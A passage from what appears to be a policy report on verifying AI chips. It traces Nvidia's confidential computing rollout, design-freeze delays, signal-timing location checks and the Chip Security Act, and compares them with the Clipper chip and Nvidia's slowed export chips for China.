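| Late 2022 | The H100 goes on sale |
| July 2023 | Nvidia offers early access to confidential computing |
| February 2024 | Nvidia releases it for general use on one H100 |
| March 2024 | Nvidia announces Blackwell |
| September 2024 | Azure makes the feature generally available |
| Around the end of 2024 | Blackwell production increases |
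| August 2025 | Nvidia supports one Blackwell chip, or eight Hopper chips without encryption between them |
| January 2026 | Nvidia launches Rubin, with protection across 72 chips |
| By 25 October 2026 | Rubin systems are shipping |

Accelerators in the same server exchange data over very fast links called NVLink, and Hopper has no efficient way to encrypt that traffic. When Nvidia extended confidential computing to eight Hopper accelerators and the four switches between them, it left these links unencrypted to improve performance. The new mode did attest to the switches as well as the accelerators, which could help an inspector check how a host had connected its chips.

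Blackwell has hardware to encrypt the links, but again customers could not use it straight away. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes up to eight Blackwell chips working in one confidential machine, with encrypted links. In release notes from the same month, Nvidia (2025) limited Blackwell to one accelerator per machine and called the restriction temporary. A reader of the white paper alone could easily have concluded that the multi-chip version was ready.

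In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that the links did not appear when a confidential machine had eight Blackwell accelerators. The customer was told that support would come in a later release. A user eventually confirmed that eight chips of the same type were working with full link encryption after only a driver update.

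Confidential computing no longer slows the chips down much. Nvidia tested it with a 2026 driver on eight-accelerator Blackwell systems running a large language model. Across 14 combinations of workload and number of users, it reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of about 4%. Nvidia published no corresponding figures for training. The 2025 release notes also list confidential computing as incompatible with a function that lets network equipment move data directly into an accelerator's memory. Large training clusters commonly use this function, so losing it could matter more to them than a 4% drop in output.

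Nvidia launched the Rubin generation in January with what it called third-generation confidential computing (Nvidia, 2026). A Vera Rubin rack contains 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors, and the protection is meant to cover all of them and the links between them. Using Nvidia's processors removes the dependence on Intel or AMD but concentrates more of the trust in one company. A training run on 100,000 accelerators would still need nearly 1,400 of these racks. Nvidia has also added attestation to some of its network cards (Nvidia, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*), which could eventually help show which racks were working together.

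By November 2026, Vera Rubin racks were shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. This does not show that customers of those clouds can use the protection across all 72 accelerators. Given the experience with Hopper and Blackwell, the release notes would be a safer guide than the launch date to when the feature became available.

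### How a company makes an accelerator

Part of the delay comes from how companies design and manufacture chips. The stages overlap, and companies divide them differently, but the usual order is as follows.

1. Architecture. Engineers decide what the chip should do, how much memory and power it will have, and which functions need their own circuits. They test these choices with simulations of the software that customers are likely to run.
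2. Detailed design. They describe the circuits in a specialised programming language and spend a great deal of time looking for errors. The design freeze comes during this stage, because each late addition could create faults in parts they have already checked.
3. Layout and tape-out. They arrange the transistors and wires, and check that signals will arrive on time before the design leaves for the factory.
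4. Test silicon. The factory makes masks, the patterned plates that it uses to print the circuits, and then produces the first chips. This typically takes several months.
5. Correction. Engineers run the first chips and look for faults. They can work around some of them in firmware, but others require new masks and another wait for the factory.
6. Volume production. The factory makes the chips in large numbers, other plants package them with memory, and manufacturers build them into servers.

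In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that it had changed one of the masks for its Blackwell chip to raise the share of working chips, and that production would begin to increase in the quarter ending in January 2025. A fault in a governance feature could cause a similar delay, or the vendor might sell the chip with the feature switched off.

Rubin's public dates show how long the later stages can take. Nvidia presented the system at its conference in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* (2026). StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that all six of the platform's chips were back from the factory by January 2026. Nvidia already described Rubin as in "full production" then, but expected partners to have products only in the second half of the year. About 19 months passed between the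 first presentation and the end of the quarter in which Nvidia reported shipments. The architecture and much of the detailed design must have come earlier.

Nvidia describes its schedule as an "annual cadence", meaning the time between generations rather than the time it takes to develop one. If a generation takes three years from architecture to sale, the company must be working on about three at once. If a government asked for a new circuit today, engineers would already have largely settled the design of the next chip, and perhaps the one after it.

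### The cost of missing a design freeze

Let F be the time from the design freeze to the first sales, S the further time until the software is ready, and I the interval between generations. A feature that is finished just before the freeze reaches users after

F + S,

while one finished just after it takes

F + I + S.

Nvidia does not publish its freeze dates, so this estimate assumes that F is 18 months. The software for a single Blackwell chip took roughly 8 months after production began to increase, and the interval is 12 months. The feature would therefore take about 26 months if it made the freeze and 38 if it missed. Neither figure includes the time needed to design the feature or the years needed to replace older chips.

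The extra 12 months matter because Nvidia sells so much in that time. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At that rate, a feature that missed one generation would be absent from about $430 billion of chips and related equipment.

Holding the chip back until the feature was ready would also be expensive. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. A one-month delay would have postponed nearly $7 billion of that, and some customers might have bought from a competitor instead. Nvidia seems very unlikely to accept this for a function that only an inspector wanted, unless a law or a very large customer required it.

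One way to reduce the risk is to include general-purpose security hardware before anyone knows exactly what it will have to do. Hopper's security processors run firmware, some of which comes with the driver package, so Nvidia can change their behaviour after selling the chip. O'Gara and colleagues similarly recommend preparing tools in advance, because putting new hardware or software into commercial production takes so long. But firmware updates only help if the original circuits are adequate. An update could not give Hopper fast link encryption, because the chip lacked the hardware.

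### Money and AI design tools

Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, compared with $5.8 billion a year earlier. These include sales and administration, so research spending was lower, but research and development normally accounts for most of the total. Operating expenses came to about $100 million a day, while the American programme for nuclear verification technology received about $70 million in six years.

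Nvidia spends little of its money on work that an inspector would recognise as verification. The money pays for new processors, networks and software, with security as one requirement among many, and Nvidia does not publish a separate cost for confidential computing. The comparison still suggests that a shortage of engineers or test equipment, which held back some nuclear projects, need not hold back a chip feature that Nvidia has decided to build. Even with these resources, Nvidia needed about 15 months to finish the Hopper software.

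AI might shorten some stages of chip design. Researchers at Google reported in 2021 that a machine-learning system could arrange a chip's main blocks in under six hours, a job that could take engineers months. Other researchers disputed how well its results compared with those of existing software. AI tools can also write circuit descriptions and help engineers look for errors, which takes up much of the design time. They have less effect on how long a factory takes to print a chip's layers.

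Rubin's schedule in 2026 gives no sign of a shorter cycle. In January, Nvidia still described new generations as annual, and it began shipping Rubin in the second half of the year, as it had forecast. This is weak evidence about the tools, because Nvidia has not published how long each stage took. It may also have used any time saved to attempt more, since its engineers had to design six chips together for the Rubin platform.

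Faster design would help vendors more than inspectors. A vendor could accept new functions later in the process, and a feature that missed one design freeze would have a shorter wait for the next. But inspectors would have to authenticate new designs more often. Tools that could check a finished chip against its design would help them more, provided both sides trusted the tools.

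## Location checks added to chips already sold

A design freeze matters much less for a governance feature that needs no new circuits. Location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is, can run as software on accelerators that already hold a key for signing messages. Developers had demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 by 2025, and in December of that year Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which now covers more than 100,000 accelerators. No law requires the tool, but Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use it.

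Location checks are meant to enforce American export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers get around the controls by buying chips through other countries. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of these sales can hide a diversion. The inspector in this case is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls. The hosts are the companies abroad that own the chips.

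### How a delay limits distance

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. O'Gara and colleagues describe the basic exchange, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline, adds details on how to run it.

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, as it does for attestation, so the landmark can tell which chip answered.
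3. The landmark measures the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because a busy network can only add to the delay.
4. The landmark converts this time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle that the chip must be inside. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

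Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so if t is the shortest round trip in milliseconds, the maximum distance in kilometres is

d = 200 × t/2 = 100t.

Suppose a company says that its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. A signal would take 3 milliseconds to make the round trip along a perfectly straight cable. Real cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to sign its reply, so the shortest measured time might be 5 milliseconds. That time would show that the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds.

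Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius, even if the chip has not moved:

| Shortest round trip | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Kuala Lumpur? | Could it be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | Yes | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | Yes | No |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | Yes | Yes |

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a host can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A smuggler could easily hide a chip's location by slowing its replies or disconnecting it, but would find it much harder to make a chip in China seem to be in Malaysia. The inspector therefore has to treat silence and slow replies as reasons to investigate.

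One way to fake a nearby chip is to use a faster link. Radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Hainan with a direct radio or satellite link could in theory reply in about 13 milliseconds. A cautious inspector could use 150t instead of 100t, which would widen the 500-kilometre circle to 750 kilometres and still exclude Hainan.

Someone could also defeat the location check by copying the chip's secret key. A small computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond in place of a chip in China, and its response times would match the claimed location. Most accelerators also need the server's main processor to handle the exchange, so designers have to make sure that this processor can only pass on messages the accelerator has signed. The method is only as secure as the chip's key and firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements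 About AI Development* warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, so a reliable version of the check could require new chips.

Accuracy depends mostly on how close the landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a radius of 79 kilometres for a chip with landmarks nearby and 298 kilometres for one whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites research in Europe that used 80 landmarks and had a typical error of under 100 kilometres. Landmarks can narrow the circles by first measuring the delays between one another, which shows how delay relates to distance on the local network. But the proposed calibration uses a curve that covers about 95% of those measurements, so the smaller circle is a statistical estimate and no longer a physical limit.

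### The Chip Security Act

The technical outline builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report with the same title from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. The report concluded that software-only location verification was feasible in the near future and suggested that chip companies start experimenting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) confirms that a rudimentary prototype worked on H100s.

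| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | IAPS proposes software-only location checks |
| By 2025 | Developers demonstrate them on H100s |
| May 2025 | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act |
| December 2025 | Nvidia announces Fleet Intelligence |
| March 2026 | A House committee passes a revised bill, which the chip industry's association opposes |
| 12 November 2026 | A congressman says that Nvidia privately called the checks feasible |
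| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia says it will require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign cloud companies |
| 3 December 2026 | The last key senator agrees to add the bill to the annual defence bill |

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would have required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The deadline would have been 180 days after the bill became law.

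The bill would require checks on a chip's location, but not a way to switch it off. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a function that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The clause means only that the bill does not require these functions, although the group describes it as a ban on them.

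Industry groups opposed location checks from early on. In July 2025, several asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, went further in March 2026 and called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

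The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version that month. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Signal timing is only one of about four methods the department could choose, and another is periodic site inspection. Rehman objects that a host could move chips before an expected inspection, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The requirement also seems to apply when chips are exported or transferred. If so, accelerators already installed abroad might never need the feature, although software could add it to many of them.

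Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of what the industry believed. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster also has an interest in showing that the bill is practical. His account is still plausible, because Nvidia had by then been offering a tool with a similar purpose for almost a year.

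The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and two other export-control bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not released the final text. According to Faisal, this bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it might not make signal timing compulsory even if enacted.

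### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a management service for companies with many accelerators. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is free and open source, and that Nvidia has promoted it for viewing accelerators across sites, monitoring their health and checking their integrity cryptographically. It estimates where the chips are using data from the servers and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that Nvidia runs the servers that measure these delays.

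On 30 November, Nvidia said the checks covered over 100,000 accelerators and that the number was growing. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, though the count presumably includes other companies' chips. It is also less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Companies with something to hide probably did not enroll voluntarily, so the early coverage likely missed the chips that mattered most.

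Fleet Intelligence does not work on every chip already sold. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia says the signed reports the tool relies on work only with its Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H100 can also sign such reports, and the early prototypes ran on it. Its exclusion therefore looks more like a decision about which products to support than a hardware limit, although doubts about its firmware may have played a part.

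Use of the tool was largely voluntary for most of its first year. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States. During BIS audits, these companies will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips.

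This is a commercial condition set by a supplier, not a legal duty. Nvidia gave no starting date, list of chips or penalty for refusing. The announcement does not cover companies that buy accelerators for their own use, or American cloud companies with data centres abroad. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check whether the chips are still there.

Some customers may accept location checks because they help them buy chips. One American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if that helped those customers get approval. Demand for the tool comes indirectly from the government, which can delay or refuse an export licence.

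### Nvidia's testimony

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He called for industry and government to work together and promised to share information. Under questioning, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, although in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

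Location checks would address only some of the committee's concerns. In an opening statement, Scott also complained that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks would not detect this, because the rented chips are where their owners say they are. The US government has responded with a separate rule, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to firms barred from buying the chips themselves.

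### What CSET found

The most thorough public assessment comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which appeared in September 2026. They compared five kinds of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
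- geolocation, using satellite positioning, the structure of the network around the chip, or signal timing.

Researchers assessed whether each method of locating a chip was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. Satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to *Transformer*.

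To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Signal timing found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. That consistency depends on the assumptions behind the simulations, but inspections are at a disadvantage because an inspector has to travel to each site, while a landmark can check thousands of chips a day remotely.

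CSET describes the total cost as "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But *Transformer* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, for an annual total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. The demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, and renting capacity might explain some of the gap. The highest figure equals about three hours of Nvidia's operating expenses.

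Voltgrid News, citing CSET, reports that signal timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. This is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two neighbouring data centres, or a site in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Signal timing also can't show who is using the chip, and well-resourced adversaries might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

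The CSET researchers therefore see location checks as a source of leads. If a chip stops responding or seems to be in the wrong country, BIS can send an inspector. Smugglers would also have to spend money to evade the checks, which might deter some, though Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how many. The report argues that earlier discussion paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses.

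CSET recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, test the results, and only then decide whether to mandate one. It also recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands. CSET wants an independent organisation, certified by BIS, to run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest. Fleet Intelligence does not meet that recommendation because Nvidia runs its servers.

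### Engineering time and waiting time

Published estimates of the engineering time needed to add location checks to chips already sold range from six months to four years. *Transformer* attributes the six-month estimate, which is for a systematic rollout on existing chips, to IAPS. Avellar, a co-author of *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists signal timing among the methods that the industry could implement in about a year, with a firmware update and a network of landmarks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years. The estimates differ partly because the last one is for a system that verifies international agreements, and the host of the chip may then be a government with the means to attack it.

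Nvidia announced its tool only seven months after the bill was introduced. Work on it may have begun before then, and the chips already had the signing keys they use for attestation. As with the INF Treaty equipment, engineers adapted existing products.

Almost a year passed between the tool's announcement and the first requirements to use it. No technical advance seems to explain the change in November 2026. Political pressure is a much more likely cause, since the change coincided with the new Commerce Department rule, the run-up to the Senate hearing and the negotiations over the defence bill.

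The legal decision is taking even longer. Nineteen months after its introduction, the bill had not become law. If Congress passes the defence bill in December 2026 with the one-year deadline, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement, about 31 months after the first bill was introduced. An engineering team working to the one-year estimate could have finished in less than half that time, so faster engineering alone would not have brought the feature into general use much sooner.

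Some of this waiting is useful, because a landmark network needs testing in the countries where it will operate. Unusual routes and congested links there could put an honest company under suspicion. The technical outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip. The system would also need a vulnerability assessment, as the IAEA's cameras did. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* objects that attaching the bill to the defence package has cut short the debate over the bill's risks. But Congress mostly argued about whether to require location checks, and the delay did not in itself produce any of this testing.

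### Why a rival state could not rely on it

Fleet Intelligence suits a government that wants help from a company under its own laws. BIS can audit Nvidia's customers, question its executives and restrict its exports, so it has some ways to check Nvidia's reports. A Chinese inspector would have none of these powers. Nvidia makes the chip, installs its key, writes the firmware and runs the landmarks. If the US government wanted to hide the location of some American accelerators, it could order Nvidia to sign false reports that would look valid to the inspector.

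A Chinese host would have the opposite concern, because the software sends information about the host's data centres to an American company. China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about suspected tracking in the summer of 2025, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). In the terms used for nuclear devices, the host would have to certify software from a rival's supplier, while an inspector from another country could not authenticate it. Export controls avoid this problem because they are not reciprocal, so the United States can check other countries' chips without having its own checked.

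The timing measurement is a better basis for trust, since neither government can change the speed of light. Each side could run its own landmarks and rely only on its own clocks. The technical outline describes a way of combining measurements that still works if some landmarks give false readings. But to narrow a chip's location to a small circle, an inspector would need landmarks close to the host's data centres, probably on the host's territory, and would have to protect them from tampering much as the IAEA protects its cameras.

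Identifying the chip would remain the harder problem, because that depends on the vendor's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* suggests instead recognising each chip by small physical differences that affect its behaviour. An inspector could record this fingerprint when the chip was first declared and would not need Nvidia to vouch for it later. This method gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic identity, and the paper claims them only for hosts that cooperate.

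A treaty on AI training would also require more than location checks. An inspector might want to confirm that 50,000 declared accelerators were still in one particular building, but a 20-mile radius could include several others. Chips the host had never declared would not respond to the check, and accelerators designed in China would need their own location feature. Even a perfectly accurate check would not show what the chips were computing.

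## The Clipper chip and Nvidia's export versions

Some of Nvidia's customers accept location checks because these help them buy chips. A function that works against the buyer is harder to sell. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993, worked and was cheap, but hardly anyone outside government bought it. From 2022, Nvidia made slower accelerators for China to comply with American export rules, and had the first model ready within weeks. Chinese companies bought them eagerly, but in 2025 Chinese officials asked whether Nvidia could track one of the models or switch it off.

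### A telephone the police could not tap

In mid-1992, AT&T finished testing the TSD-3600, a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Wiretappers then had no practical way to break its encryption. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the US government, hurriedly drew up an alternative. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T when the project became public.

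The NSA already had most of the technology. It had started designing the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, in 1985 and finished evaluating it in 1990. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the Clipper chip came entirely from an older NSA programme called Capstone.

In February 1993, the FBI's director told the White House that the NSA had developed Clipper at the Justice Department's request (Sessions, 1993). AT&T agreed to put the chip in its device and recalled the original model. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices. The White House announced the chip on 16 April, and the new device went on sale that year, little more than a year after AT&T's tests.

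The system worked as follows.

1. Mykotronx, the company that designed the chip's circuits, programmed each chip with its own secret key. Two government departments each kept half of a copy of the key.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary 80-bit key. The chip then sent a 128-bit message containing its serial number (32 bits), the temporary key encrypted with its secret key (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting changes (16 bits).
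3. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt the call unless this message passed its checks.
4. Police with a court order could read the serial number, get both halves of that chip's key and use them to recover the temporary key.

In 1994, Blaze found a way to bypass the third step. The receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not verify that the encrypted copy of the temporary key was real. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A modified device could try random messages until one passed, usually within a few hundred thousand attempts, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

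The Clipper chip's encryption held up, but the part meant to make users give the government truthful information failed about a year after the chip's announcement. An AI chip could similarly do its calculations perfectly and still let its owner falsify its reports.

### Few buyers outside government

The chip was inexpensive. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives an initial price of $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed. The FBI expected each complete device to cost about $1,000 with either the original encryption or Clipper, so the access function added little or nothing to the price. The secure telephones the government already used cost about twice as much.

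AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 devices by early 1996, and that total includes two models without a Clipper chip. The FBI had planned to buy 9,000 for the government. If it bought them all, other buyers took at most about 6,000. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major customer and that most of its devices stayed unopened in storage for over ten years.

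The government could not make anyone use the chip. *Public Encryption Management* (White House, 1993) says the president directed the attorney general to "request" that manufacturers install it, and *Statement by the Press Secretary* (White House, 1993) calls the programme voluntary. The president expected a federal standard within six months. It took ten, coming out in February 1994, and even federal agencies did not have to use it. Crypto Museum describes the chip as defunct by 1996. Officials promoted similar schemes under other names for a few more years, then dropped them and relaxed the export rules on encryption.

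Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even with a sounder chip. A database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for spies. Software was also making encryption almost free, while Clipper required special hardware. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists other explanations, including court challenges, disagreement between the White House and Congress, and the industry's fear of losing foreign customers. It also says earlier studies did little to work out how much each one mattered.

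The Fortezza card, a related product, suggests that the choice of customer mattered a great deal. It plugged into a computer, used the same algorithm, and gave the government access to keys in the same way. According to the National Research Council, the NSA asked suppliers for 750,000 of the cards for the Defense Department's messaging system. That order was at least 50 times AT&T's total sales, though the number of cards actually used may have been smaller. The government was buying the cards for itself and wanted the access to keys, so it didn't have to persuade an unwilling buyer.

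### Slower chips for China

Nvidia, by contrast, made its export versions because it wanted to sell chips in China, and making them slower was the only legal way to do so.

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for accelerators that exceeded two limits at once, one on computing performance and one on the speed of their links to other chips. The performance score is

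P = T × b,

where T is the number of operations per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number the chip works with. The limits were a score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600. The rule therefore covered the A100 and the newer, faster H100.

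The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia only needed to slow the links. Its A800 had the same computing performance as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Officials had warned Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences, and in November, a month after the rule, the company confirmed that it was selling the A800. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, an H100 with slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which performed nearly as well as the best American models.

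The Commerce Department closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, and lower limits applied to chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these lower limits. Its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is below one of the limits, 2,400. Dividing that score by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives 2.9, which is below the relevant limit of 3.2.

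| Date | US rule or decision | Nvidia's chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both high performance and fast links need licences | A800 (November 2022) and H800 (March 2023) |
| October 2023 | Performance alone is enough | H20 (early 2024) |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | Officials say they will grant licences for the H20 | Nvidia prepares to sell the H20 again |
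| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip | |
| January 2026 | Officials start to review H200 applications individually | H200s arrive in small numbers by August |

The A800 and H800 needed very little engineering. Chip companies routinely switch off circuits or cap speeds after manufacture to sell partly faulty chips as cheaper models. The H20 was a bigger change. It had about 15% of the H100's computing performance but more memory, and server makers reportedly had trouble fitting it into their machines, which delayed it by a few months. Even so, it used the existing Hopper design, so Nvidia did not have to wait for a new generation, as it did for encrypted links between accelerators.

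### Limiting a chip and making it report

Reducing a chip's performance takes less time than making it report accurately, partly because a limit is easy to check. An American official could buy an A800 and measure the speed of its links. The chip needs no secret key, no server to receive messages and no software updates. If Nvidia permanently disables the circuits at the factory, the buyer is also unlikely to be able to restore them.

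A reporting function has to keep working for years on a chip held by someone who may benefit from false reports. It needs protected keys and firmware, and someone has to notice if it stops working. The Clipper chip had secret keys, tamper-resistant packaging and a classified algorithm, but one researcher with a card reader still found a way to bypass its reporting.

Limits are weaker if they depend on what the chip is doing. In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its RTX 3060 graphics card would run at about half speed when it detected a common kind of cryptocurrency mining. A month later, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction. An AI agreement that banned some kinds of training and allowed others would require chips to make harder distinctions, and users would have more to gain from evading the limits.

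The export versions are a poor guide to how long a verification function would take to develop, because slowing a chip does not give anyone a way to find out where it is, how many others are connected to it or what its owner is training. But Nvidia produced the A800 quickly, which shows how fast a vendor can respond when a small change lets it keep selling to a large market.

### China questions the H20

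On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip and supply documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

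On 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a denial titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He used the Clipper chip as a warning of what happens when governments put hidden access into hardware, and contrasted this with optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool Nvidia announced four months later, fitted that description at first, but some foreign cloud companies now have to use it.

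Nvidia's denial could not have reassured a suspicious government. Hopper chips run firmware that Nvidia signs and does not fully publish, so Chinese engineers would have had to show that it contained no hidden function. The host in nuclear verification faces the same certification problem, but in this case nobody had agreed on a procedure for solving it. A proposal in Congress was enough to raise the question about a chip already on the market.

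The incident also gives vendors a reason not to discuss what their chips can do. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia would not say whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Confirming that it could might have pleased Congress but alarmed customers abroad.

In August 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The following month, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

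It is hard to tell how much of this was due to fear of tracking. The regulator also discouraged sales of the RTX Pro 6000D, although it had not alleged that this chip contained a tracking function. China also wants its own chip industry to grow, and security concerns give it a publicly acceptable reason to reject American chips. Suspicion of the H20 probably made the policy easier to justify but was not its main cause.

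### The position in late 2026

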